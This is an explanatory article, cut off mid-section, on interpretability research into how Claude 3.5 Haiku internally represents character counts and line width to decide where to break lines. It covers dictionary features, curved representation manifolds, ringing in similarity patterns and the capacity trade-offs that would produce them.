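# How language models count what they are never told: the geometry of internal counts

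## The line-breaking task and the quantities a model must work out

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model receives it as an integer, its entry number in a fixed vocabulary. This integer doesn't encode how the text looks on a page. Emails, source code, chat logs, court rulings and scanned articles often have a maximum line length, so a model that continues such a document has to put line breaks in the right places. The right place for a break depends on how many characters are already on the current line, and the tokens don't include that count.

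A count of this kind is an unsupplied variable, meaning a quantity that the input determines but does not state, so the model must compute it. For example, line width is unsupplied when the input is a page of text whose lines all stop short of 72 characters, though it can be worked out from their lengths. It would be supplied if the input included an instruction to wrap at 72 characters.

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network computes a variable it was never given, and in what form it holds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this field to a programmer's attempt to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, gave a detailed answer for line breaking. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and studied the company's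 own model Claude 3.5 Haiku; an archival version, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), followed under the same title. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described Haiku as a frontier model in March 2025, but by late 2026 it no longer was one, so a finding about Haiku needs separate confirmation before anyone applies it to current systems. Other models can also break lines, even very small ones, given enough context.

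### The aluminum prompt

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the task with two prompts about engineers choosing a chemical element, both wrapped at 50 characters. The last line of one prompt is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The other prompt is identical except that it has 50 in place of 13. Element 13 is aluminum and element 50 is tin, so the prompts call for different next words, but both lines are 42 characters long up to that point, including spaces and punctuation.

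That leaves 8 characters. A token for an ordinary word usually includes the space before it, so " tin" takes 4 characters and brings the line to 46, within the limit. " aluminum" takes 9 and would bring the line to 51, one over the limit, so the correct next token is a newline, followed by "aluminum".

A person typing this text would see the right margin approaching, but the model receives only a list of integers, one per token. Counting tokens is a poor substitute for counting characters because tokens differ in length. The prompt also doesn't state the line width, which is 50 characters. Each line break shows that the last word on the line fit and that the next word would not have. The first line of the aluminum prompt has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53. The second line has 47, and adding "element" would have made it 55. These two lines show that the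 width is at least 49 and at most 52.

The word " aluminum" could still fit within that range, at a width of 51 or 52, or only at 52 if a full stop came straight after it. A newline is therefore likely but not certain, and Haiku gave it a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model makes approximate use of the lengths of earlier lines. They left open whether it takes the longest length or some kind of running average, and they did not try to establish how close it comes to the best possible inference from bounds like these on the line width.

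### Four quantities

Four unsupplied variables enter the calculation. Token length is the number of characters in a token. Character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including the current token. Line width is the maximum line length that the text keeps to. Characters remaining is the line width minus the character count. If ℓ stands for token length and the line so far consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

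character count: c = ℓ(t₁) + ℓ(t₂) + … + ℓ(tₙ)

characters remaining: r = w − c, where w is the line width

and the line should break when ℓ(next word) > r. For the two prompts the values are:

| Quantity | "tin" prompt | "aluminum" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Character count at "called" | 42 | 42 |
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Length of the next word, with its space | 4 | 9 |
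| Line length if the word stays | 46 | 51 |
| Correct next token | " tin" | newline |

The sum is simple, but the model must work out every term in it. Even the token length is missing from the input. The integer for " aluminum" does not indicate that the token has 9 characters, and the model can have such lengths only because training has stored them in its weights. The character count changes at every token. It is 35 at "also", and " called" adds 7. The line width stays the same throughout the document, but the model can infer it only from lines that have already ended.

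The last term, the length of the next word, depends on a prediction. The text so far doesn't contain the word "aluminum". To predict the next token, the model has to identify the element with atomic number 13 and then work out whether its name fits on the line. Ordinary text adds complications that the formula leaves out, such as words made of several tokens, or punctuation that has to stay on the same line as the word before it.

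### Prose rewrapped at known widths

To study these quantities across many texts rather than one pair of prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the correct value of each quantity at every token. They took varied prose, removed all the newlines, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within k characters. They did this for 28 values of k, from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. Because the same word falls at a different point of the line in each version, a signal that follows the character count across all the versions cannot simply be a response to the word.

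Their example is the opening sentence of the Gettysburg Address at k = 40, which takes up five lines. The four line breaks fall as follows:

| Line | Last word | Characters | First word of the next line | Length if that word had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | our | 34 | fathers | 42 |
| 2 | continent, | 40 | a | 42 |
| 3 | and | 39 | dedicated | 49 |
| 4 | all | 37 | men | 41 |

The first four line breaks are enough to determine the width. After the first, the width could be anything from 34 to 41 characters, since " fathers" would have taken the line to 42. The second line is 40 characters long, so the width must be 40 or 41. The third break doesn't narrow this further, because " dedicated" is too long to fit at either width. At the fourth break, " men" would have taken the line to 41 characters and did not fit, so the width is 40.

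Haiku's performance follows a similar pattern. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 200 prose passages wrapped at widths from 20 to 140 characters in steps of 20. They measured how much probability it gave to a newline at each actual line ending, and how often a newline was its top prediction. At every width the model adapted to the text, and by the third line it predicted newlines at the correct positions with high probability. Some mistakes would remain even if its estimate of the line length were perfect, because it can also predict the wrong next word. With 8 characters left, a model that wrongly expects " tin" should not predict a newline, since " tin" would fit on the line.

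Gurnee and colleagues chose the task partly because the model performs it well. Fixed-width text is common in training data, so training rewards language models for handling it well, and the researchers suspect that this skill is why the mechanism they found is so clean. A clean mechanism for a task so common in training does not show that models count as cleanly when asked for, say, the number of letters in a word.

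### Tools for looking inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

Each token position has a residual stream, a vector (list of numbers) to which every layer adds its output. Suppose the vector had only three numbers and the token "called" entered as (2, 0, 0). If an early layer added (0, 5, 0) to record the token's position on the line, the stream would hold (2, 5, 0), and a later layer could use either fact without disturbing the other. Elhage and colleagues note that real residual streams have between hundreds and tens of thousands of dimensions. Information in them mostly lies along directions that combine many coordinates. A small set of directions that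 carry one kind of information forms a subspace. What one layer writes into a subspace stays there unless another layer removes it.

An attention head is a component that copies transformed information from earlier positions to the current one. Each attention part has many heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two circuits. The QK circuit decides where the head attends. It turns the residual stream at the current position into a query vector and the stream at each available position into a key vector, takes the dot product of the query with every key (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results), and converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. Two scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The OV circuit decides what the head writes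 once it attends somewhere. In symbols, if xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds to position i the sum

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where the product W_O W_V is a fixed matrix, the head's OV circuit.

One example they found involves the name " Ralph", which is a single token when a space precedes it. Without the space, say after an opening quotation mark, it splits into two tokens, "R" and "alph". Some heads specialize in this situation. At the token "R", the QK circuit directs the head's attention back to an earlier " Ralph", and the OV circuit writes a vector that raises the probability of "alph" as the next token. The two circuits can do very different things, so in line breaking the QK circuit can compare quantities while the OV circuit passes on the result.

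To find out whether the stream contains a quantity, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads the quantity from a model's activations (the numbers a network produces while it runs). A probe for the character count would take the residual stream at "called" and return something close to 42. The usual score for a regression probe is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. If the true counts are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and the probe returns 12, 19, 33, 38 and 48, the squared errors sum to 22 and the squared deviations to 1,000, so R² is 0.978. A high score means that researchers can read the count from the activations, but they have to alter the activations in an experiment to find out whether the model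 uses it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, ordered by how much variance each captures. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have two coordinates each, but they lie on one diagonal, so a single component captures all of their variance. Residual streams have thousands of coordinates, and PCA can show how few directions are enough to describe the differences between, for example, the average activations at character counts 1, 2, 3 and so on.

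Probes and PCA both need a researcher who already has a quantity in mind, but an algorithm such as a sparse autoencoder can find large numbers of dictionary features without one. A dictionary feature is a direction that is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million features. One of these features is active on tokens roughly 35 to 55 characters into a line, including "called" in the aluminum prompt.

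An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features contributed to other features and to the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduce it with a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, whose acronym the model must complete after the letter N. In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for the output "DAG". An unedited graph can have millions of connections. Pruning cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of ten but loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

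Gurnee and colleagues used the graph for the aluminum prompt to find the order of the computation. Features for token length come first, and the model accumulates them into features for the character count of the current line and for the width of the previous one. It then combines count and width into features for the characters remaining, a subtraction it makes before using the length of the next word. Late in the network, these features and those for the predicted next word, "aluminum", together activate features that raise the probability of a newline.

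The team first worked without such a graph, using probes and activation patching (replacing activations in one run with activations from another run or with an average), and made little progress. They did not yet know that character count and line width were separate variables in the model. In hindsight, they had been training probes for the wrong things, such as a blend of current position and line width, which Haiku does not represent cleanly. This seems to me the episode's best argument for unsupervised features.

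Attribution graphs take the attention pattern on a prompt as given, so they trace a head's output but not why it attended where it did. The model compares character count with line width when it computes that pattern, so Gurnee and colleagues had to examine the QK circuits separately. The graphs also describe a more readable stand-in for the model, so Ameisen and colleagues check them by perturbing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. The two mostly agree, with some deviations.

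A representation manifold is a continuous shape on which activations lie as a quantity varies. The tip of a clock's hour hand gives a simple example. The time alone fixes its position, but the circle it travels along needs two dimensions, and 11 o'clock ends up close to 1 o'clock although the numbers are far apart. As the character count changes in Haiku, its representation also moves along a curve that twists through about six dimensions of the residual stream.

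## How the character count is represented

A linear probe can read the character count from Haiku's residual stream, even though the count does not lie on a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe on the stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0), and it reached an R² of 0.985. This result would also be expected if the model stored the count along a single direction, with each extra character moving the activation one step further along it, but the researchers warn against drawing that conclusion from the score.

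Both things can be true because a linear probe uses only one direction. A spiral staircase gives the idea: anyone who knows how high a climber has got can work out which step the climber is on, although the climber has been walking in circles. In coordinates, count c could sit at the point

(cos(2πc/T), sin(2πc/T), c/T)

where T is the number of characters in one full turn. A probe that takes the third coordinate and multiplies it by T recovers the count exactly, with an R² of 1, whatever the other two coordinates do. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found an arrangement close to this in Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model with public weights. Two principal components of its average activations rotate as the count grows, and a third rises almost steadily.

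Findings about written numbers also seemed to conflict. Some researchers found that models space the numbers logarithmically, with large ones crowded together, while others trained linear probes and concluded that the spacing was even. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* that the two findings are compatible, because a smooth logarithmic scale is straight enough over short stretches for a linear probe to work.

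A high R² can also leave large errors when the range of values is wide. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their variance would be about 1,875. An R² of 0.985 would leave 1.5% of that unexplained, or about 28, for a typical error of a little over 5 characters. An error that large could change the answer in the aluminum prompt, where the model has to determine whether a 9-character word fits into 8 characters.

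### Four descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues replace the straight line with four descriptions of the count, which they treat as complementary views of the same object.

| Description | What gives the count for a token | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dictionary features | How active each feature is | Getting oriented |
| Six-dimensional subspace | The activation's position in the subspace | Altering the count in experiments |
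| Curve inside the subspace | The nearest point on the curve | Following how heads build and compare counts |
| 150 logistic probes | A probability for each count from 1 to 150 | Analysing the weight matrices of single heads |

The subspace and the curve come from averages. Using the rewrapped prose, the researchers averaged the residual streams after layer 2 over all tokens with a count of 1, then did the same for each count up to 150. Averaging over many different words removes most of what is specific to each, so the differences between the 150 averages mainly reflect the count. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of the averages, whereas a straight line would need only one. These six directions make up the character count subspace. The 95% applies only to the averages, because the activation at a single token also varies with the word's meaning, its grammar and much else.

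Plotted on the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. On the other three, the twist is more complicated. One can estimate the count at a token by projecting its activation onto this six-dimensional subspace and finding the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the projection as the model's confidence in the estimate. PCA can give a misleading picture of the shape, but the dictionary features provide further evidence for it, because they trace the same curve and the crosscoder learned them without PCA.

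The subspace is useful for experiments because it gives researchers a small, definite part of the activation to remove or replace. The curve is more useful for understanding the calculation. An attention head that shifts every count by the same amount slides the whole curve along itself, which is easier to follow than separate changes to ten features.

### How neighbouring features locate a count

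Gurnee and colleagues found the features first. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, two were active on "called": the one for counts of 35 to 55, and another that seemed to respond at counts of 45 to 65. The count there is 42, just outside the second range, so these limits are approximate. To find the rest, the researchers calculated the average activity of each feature at each count. They kept the ten features whose activity rose and fell smoothly and differed strongly between counts.

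Each feature has an encoder, which works like a small probe and determines how active the feature is, and a decoder, the direction that the feature contributes when the crosscoder rebuilds the activation. The ranges of the ten features overlap, and at most counts two of them are active. Invented figures show how two features can pick out one count. Suppose that feature A peaks at 40 characters and feature B at 52, and that between those peaks A falls and B rises like a cosine and a sine:

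| Count | Activity of A | Activity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 42 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 52 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At "called", feature A's activity is 0.97 and feature B's is 0.26. The ratio 0.26/0.97 is the tangent of 15 degrees, which is one sixth of the way from 0 to 90 degrees. The count is therefore one sixth of the way from feature A's peak at 40 to feature B's peak at 52, which is 42. Feature A alone could not distinguish 42 from 38, because its activity is about the same at both, but feature B is inactive at 38.

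The same case shows how the features produce a curve. At a count of 42, the crosscoder adds 0.97 times the decoder of A to 0.26 times the decoder of B, so the sum points mostly along A and slightly towards B. As the count goes from 40 to 52, the sum rotates from A's decoder to B's. Halving both activities would keep their ratio, and therefore the count, the same, but would halve the length of the sum. In the curve description, a shorter sum means lower confidence.

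Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Haiku by rebuilding activations from the ten features alone and averaging the results at each count. The rebuilt averages follow the real curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature decoders. Two or three neighbouring features at a time are enough to approximate all 150 points well.

Dictionary features divide up other curves in a similar way. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and examined quantities such as years, temperatures and days of the week. Individual features covered short stretches of a curve and together approximated it in nearly straight pieces. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that only the whole group carries the geometry, so a researcher who looks at one feature alone will miss it. The Haiku team ran into this problem with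 dozens of features related to newlines or wrapped text. They could not tell the features apart by browsing examples, only by measuring them on text with known counts.

The number of features might be an artifact of the method. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the autoencoders could slightly reduce their training loss by using more features, each active on fewer points. If crosscoders behaved this way on Haiku, a bigger dictionary would divide the line into smaller ranges, and the number of features would depend more on the dictionary than on the model. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, with some splitting. Three features respond at roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at every line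 width, another responds more strongly in text with long lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. The division of the line is therefore fairly stable across dictionary sizes, though all the dictionaries came from the same method and the same model.

### The 150 probes and the ringing pattern

The fourth description treats the count as a choice between 150 categories. Gurnee and colleagues trained one logistic probe for each count from 1 to 150 and used a softmax function to turn the probes' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Perfect probes would assign all the probability at "called" to 42. Probes trained after layer 1 have a root mean squared error of 5 characters, which the researchers take as a sign of noise in the representation itself. This fits the wide ranges of the features. The error is an upper limit on that noise, since a better method of reading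 the activations might recover the count more accurately. It also describes an early stage of the computation, before the next layers sharpen the count.

Each probe's weight vector is a direction that stands for one count. Researchers can multiply these vectors by an attention head's matrices to see which counts the head matches with each other, or which count it writes. Six components capture 82% of the variance of the 150 weight vectors.

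A probe for one character count responds most strongly to tokens with that count. The response weakens as a token's count gets further from that value, but unexpectedly rises again at greater distances. In a chart of all the probes against all the counts, this rise appears as two faint bands on each side of the main diagonal.

The same pattern, called ringing, appears in cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for every pair of average activations, of probe vectors and of feature decoders. In all three sets, the similarity is high for nearby counts, negative for more distant counts and positive again for counts still farther apart.

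Points along a straight line could not produce this ringing, because the angle between two of them, seen from the origin, never shrinks as the second moves further from the first. Their similarity could fall but not recover. A flaw in one method is also unlikely to explain the ringing in all three sets of vectors, because they come from different procedures. The averages need no training, the researchers trained the probes with the correct counts as labels, and the crosscoder learned its decoders without labels. The ringing grows stronger through the first layers. In probes trained after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the central peak narrows at each step and the secondary peaks rise. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ringing to packing many distinguishable values into few dimensions.

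### Why the ranges widen

Features for high counts cover wider ranges than features for low counts, and the probes show the same trend. Gurnee and colleagues call this dilation. They did not test what causes it, but they suspect that the start of the line anchors the whole family of features.

A likely contributor is that low counts are more common. A line must pass 10 characters to reach 120, and many lines end in between. In the rewrapped prose, only 7 of the 28 widths allow a line of 120 characters. A system with limited capacity makes fewer mistakes overall if it distinguishes most finely between the values that occur most often, a principle known in the study of perception as efficient coding. When the frequency of a value is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the value, the most informative scale is logarithmic, so that equal ratios take up equal space. *Neural scaling laws for an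 uncertain world* (2016) applies this to detectors that each cover a range of values, and concludes that the width of the range should grow in proportion to the value at its centre. If one detector covers 10 characters around a count of 40, a detector centred on 120 would cover 30.

There is some evidence that language models follow this principle for written numbers. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of whole numbers up to 1,000 falls roughly as a power of the number, with an exponent of 0.77. An exponent of 1 would mean that frequency is inversely proportional to the number. In Llama and Mistral models, a logarithmic scale matched the distances between number representations better than a linear scale at every layer in the main analysis. The evidence is less direct for character counts, which, unlike written numbers, do not appear in the input. Todd and colleagues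 found that Llama-3.1-8B places line breaks less accurately in text with long lines, which they note fits the idea that rarely seen values have the most distorted geometry.

Haiku's dilation also appears milder than strict proportionality would require. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widening as slow. When they fit the curve with sine and cosine waves, which do not account for dilation, the fit captured at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

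Errors in adding up token lengths could have a similar effect. If the model's estimate of each token's length is slightly off, and these errors are independent, the uncertainty in the total grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A line with four times as many tokens would have twice the uncertainty, even if all counts were equally common in training. The measurements in Haiku do not distinguish this explanation from the first, and both could contribute.

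### Place cells and the sense of number

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. On a straight track, each place cell is active along its own stretch, and a group of them covers the whole length, much as the ten features cover a line of text. The researchers also compare the count features to features in image-recognition networks that respond to curves at particular angles. In each case, many units, each with a limited range, together represent a continuous quantity.

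The dilation has been compared with human number perception. At a glance, people can tell 10 dots from 12 more easily than 100 from 102, because this ability depends on the ratio between the numbers rather than the difference, a pattern known as Weber's law. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which young children and people with little formal education placed larger numbers closer together on a line. With schooling, people space the numbers more evenly, but they still compress the larger ones when they have to estimate.

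Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels suggestive and the analogies imperfect, and they hope that neuroscience and interpretability can borrow ideas from each other. They do not claim that Haiku counts characters by the mechanism animals use to navigate, and they describe some properties of its representation as specific to the residual stream. The units also differ, since a place cell is a physical neuron that researchers can record, while a count feature is a direction that a crosscoder found in the activations.

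Similar geometry does not guarantee similar abilities either. The Llama and Mistral models that Cacioli tested also space durations and distances logarithmically, yet they did no better than chance at judging which of two durations or distances was larger.

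## Why training produces a rippled curve

Language models learn to count characters without being told to. In the main phase of training, a model reads text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a large amount of text. This procedure includes no character count, so a count can develop only if it makes the next token easier to predict.

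### What a count is worth in prediction

Suppose a document has lines of about 50 characters. Gurnee and colleagues put the average token at about 4.5 characters, so each line has around 11 tokens and then a newline. A model that has learned this rate but cannot tell how far along the line it is does best by giving the newline a probability of 1/12 at every token. Its loss is then 2.48 nats at the newline, plus a total of 0.96 nats over the other 11 tokens, because it always gives some probability to a newline that doesn't come. In the aluminum prompt, Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79, so its loss there was 0.24 nats.

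Counting tokens since the last newline would save only part of the difference, because tokens differ in length.

The count also helps the model predict the token after a line break. If a line stops short of the width, the next word was too long for the space that remained. The first line of the Gettysburg example ends at 34 of 40 characters, so the next word, with its space, must take up more than 6. This rules out "the" and "we". The actual word, "fathers", takes up 8. Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features in Haiku for the number of characters left over when the previous line ended.

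Even very small models learn to place these newlines. Gurnee and colleagues cite *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), in which Michaud, Liu and others tried to divide a model's abilities into separate skills. They studied the smallest model in the open Pythia series, which has 70 million parameters. For each token, they computed the gradient, the change in the weights that would improve the prediction of that token, and then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Newlines in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 groups. This is evidence that line breaking is a distinct skill that training rewards early, though it does not show how the small model does it.

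The same incentive applies to any unstated variable that affects what comes next in the text. Shai, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. They trained transformers on artificial sequences generated by processes with hidden states, so they could calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would have to track. Because such a predictor never sees the hidden state, it holds a belief state, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it after every token. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers recorded the residual stream over all inputs and found a two-dimensional projection of it that closely matched the fractal.

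In wrapped text, the hidden state would be the character count and the line width. The tokens determine the count but leave the width uncertain at first, as in the Gettysburg example, so an ideal predictor would assign a probability to each possible width. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty in its counting, so it is an open question whether the model has anything like a belief state over counts or widths.

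Applied literally, the idea would also require far more dimensions than Haiku mainly uses. A belief state for a count from 1 to 150 has 150 probabilities, and a predictor that is sure of the count puts all the probability on one value. A faithful linear copy of those belief states would place the 150 counts at equal distances from one another, which takes 149 dimensions. In Haiku, six dimensions capture nearly all the variation between the average activations for different counts. The reward for prediction explains why the model has a count, but not why the counts lie on a rippled curve.

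### One dimension, 150 dimensions or a few

Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise between saving space and keeping counts distinguishable. The simplest layout would place the counts at equal steps along a single direction, so if count 1 has length δ, count 150 has length 150δ. Each step has to be large enough to stand out from the noise, but a vector that grows this much causes problems in a transformer. Smaller steps would make neighbouring counts blur together.

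Normalisation makes counts on a straight line even harder to tell apart. Before a layer reads the residual stream, it rescales the vector to a standard size, so mostly the direction survives. All points on a ray from the origin have the same direction. Points on a line that misses the origin have different directions, but these span at most 180 degrees, however long the line is. Suppose such a line passes 10 units from the origin, with count 75 at the nearest point and one unit per character. Counts 75 and 76 are then 5.7 degrees apart as seen from the origin, but counts 149 and 150 are only 0.1 degrees apart.

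At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction at right angles to all the others. Every pair would be easy to distinguish, but this would use 150 dimensions of a stream that also has to carry everything else the model computes about the text. Gurnee and colleagues add that this layout handles errors badly. If the model miscounted 42 characters as 43, it would write a vector at right angles to the correct one, which would give later layers no information that the estimate was nearly right.

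A curve that bends through a few dimensions avoids both problems. All its points can be at similar distances from the origin, with neighbouring counts close enough together that small errors do little harm and distant counts far apart.

The extra dimensions also let later layers compute more. If the count lies along one direction, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily as the count grows, so it cannot pick out counts near 42, for example. A dot product between the count and the line width would multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep growing without marking the point where they are equal. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. A linear readout can recover the value itself from an arc in two dimensions. If later layers need every polynomial of the value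 up to degree p, the curve has to pass through p + 2 dimensions, which means four for quadratics. Their working hypothesis is that networks arrange their representations to make such readouts possible.

If capacity shapes the curve, a quantity with fewer values should need fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found this for characters remaining, which they measured only up to 40. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in that case. However, the comparison comes from one trained model, and they did not train others with more or less room in the residual stream to see whether the curve changes.

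### Where the ringing comes from

The compromise also explains ringing, the rebound in similarity between distant counts. Gurnee and colleagues derive it for points on a closed loop, which simplifies the mathematics because a loop has no ends. They start with an ideal set of vectors in which neighbours are similar and all other pairs are at right angles, then find the best approximation of these vectors in a few dimensions.

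For example, suppose 12 points lie on a loop, and the similarity is 1 between a point and itself, 0.5 between neighbours and 0 at distances of 2 or more. The 12-by-12 table of these similarities is a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. The eigenvectors of such a matrix, the patterns that multiplication by the matrix only stretches or shrinks, are waves around the loop.

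It takes one line to check this. Let point j have the value cos(θj), where θ = πm/6 and m is the number of times the wave goes up and down in one trip round the loop. Multiplying by the matrix adds half of each neighbour's value to the value at j:

cos(θj) + ½cos(θ(j − 1)) + ½cos(θ(j + 1)) = (1 + cos θ) · cos(θj)

The wave keeps its shape, and its size changes by the factor 1 + cos(πm/6). This factor, called the eigenvalue, measures how much the wave contributes to the similarities. Each wave except those at m = 0 and m = 6 has a sine version with the same eigenvalue.

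| Waves per trip round the loop (m) | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1 |

Now suppose there is only room for five dimensions. The copy with the smallest squared error keeps the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the constant pattern and the two slowest pairs of waves. Their eigenvalues add up to 8.73 out of a total of 12. After rescaling all vectors to length 1, the similarity at distance d is

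s(d) = (2 + 3.73 cos(30°d) + 3 cos(60°d)) / 8.73

At distance 4, for example, both cosines are −0.5, which gives −1.37/8.73, or −0.16. The full results are:

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal similarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The central peak has widened, and beyond it the similarity drops below zero, then rises to 0.15 on the far side of the loop. This happens because a narrow peak requires fast waves as well as slow ones. In the ideal table, the fast waves cancel the slow ones everywhere outside the peak. Without the fast waves, the slow ones remain as ripples. The same effect occurs in sound and image processing, where a signal that has lost its high frequencies oscillates around sharp edges.

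The derivation also explains a change across Haiku's layers, where the central peak narrows and the outer peaks rise. If the ideal table in the example were sharper, with a similarity of 0 even between neighbours, all the waves would have equal weight. Keeping the same five waves would then give similarities of 0.75 at distance 1, 0.20 at distance 2 and 0.20 at distance 6, so the peak would be narrower and the rebound higher than before.

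Gurnee and colleagues credit a 2023 post by Adam Yedidia with one of the earliest observations of ringing, in GPT-2. The model learns a vector for each token position in the input, and these vectors form a helix. Because it is given each position and does not have to compute it, this suggests that the ripples have more to do with fitting an ordered series into a limited number of dimensions than with how the model obtains the values.

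### Sliding the curve along itself

Curves made of waves have another property, which matters later when the model compares the count with the line width. In the five-dimensional copy, point j has the coordinates

(0.48, 0.65 cos(30°j), 0.65 sin(30°j), 0.59 cos(60°j), 0.59 sin(60°j))

The two coordinates with 30°j trace a circle once as j runs through the 12 points, and the two with 60°j trace a circle twice. Rotating the first pair by 30 degrees and the second by 60 degrees moves every point on by one place, so a single fixed matrix slides the whole curve along itself. Rotations of the same pairs by 90 and 180 degrees would move every point three places.

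On most bent curves, no single linear map can move every point to the next one. In five dimensions, a linear map is fully determined by where it sends five independent points, so a map that takes points 0–4 to points 1–5 also fixes where the remaining seven go. On a curve with irregular bends, those seven generally miss their targets. On a curve made of waves, they land in the right places because shifting the loop by one place leaves the table of similarities unchanged.

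Gurnee and colleagues report that Haiku's count curve allows such a slide. Its shape is also close to a sum of waves. Their sine and cosine fit came within 10% of the variance captured by PCA, which is the most that any choice of the same number of directions can capture.

### A simulation with attracting and repelling points

The derivation starts from a table of ideal similarities and cuts it down. Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without a table or waves, in a physical simulation of 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repels all the others. They chose six neighbours to match the typical error of the count probes, and joined the ends of the sequence into a loop. The points start at random positions and move under these forces with some friction, and the program returns them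 to the sphere's surface after each small step.

A plain circle would place neighbouring points close enough for their attraction, but it would leave the points that repel each other too close together. The repulsion lengthens the loop, which has to stay on the sphere and so bends into the other dimensions. Once the points settle, a chart of their similarities shows two rings.

As the capacity argument suggests, the curve bends and rings more when there are more dimensions or when each point attracts fewer neighbours. As the number of points grows and the zone of attraction narrows, the curve approaches one that fills the available space. In three dimensions, the loop takes the shape of a baseball seam. Modell and colleagues had found similar shapes in language models for colours, dates and years. The simulation sometimes gets stuck in a poor arrangement, but widening the zone of attraction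 and then narrowing it again usually fixes this.

The simulation strengthens the case for ringing by showing that crowding alone can produce it. But the simulated curve has no linear map that slides it along itself, so a researcher who sees ringing in a model cannot infer that such a map exists. Haiku's curve has both ringing and the map, which puts it closer to the curve made of waves. Training probably favoured a curve that can slide over one that only spaces out the counts because sliding helps the model find the end of the line, but nobody has tested this by comparing models trained with and without the need to find it.

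### Geometry from the statistics of text

A different explanation for the waves starts from the training data. Modell and colleagues lay some of the groundwork by defining a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. For example, the distance between two years is the number of years separating them, and the distance between two dates is measured around a calendar. Modell and colleagues assume that nearby values have nearby representations and that no two values share a representation. They also assume that, over short distances, the cosine similarity of two representations depends only on the distance between their values and falls as that distance grows. They prove from these assumptions that distances measured along the curve are proportional to distances between values. Ringing does not contradict this, because the assumption about similarity covers only nearby values.

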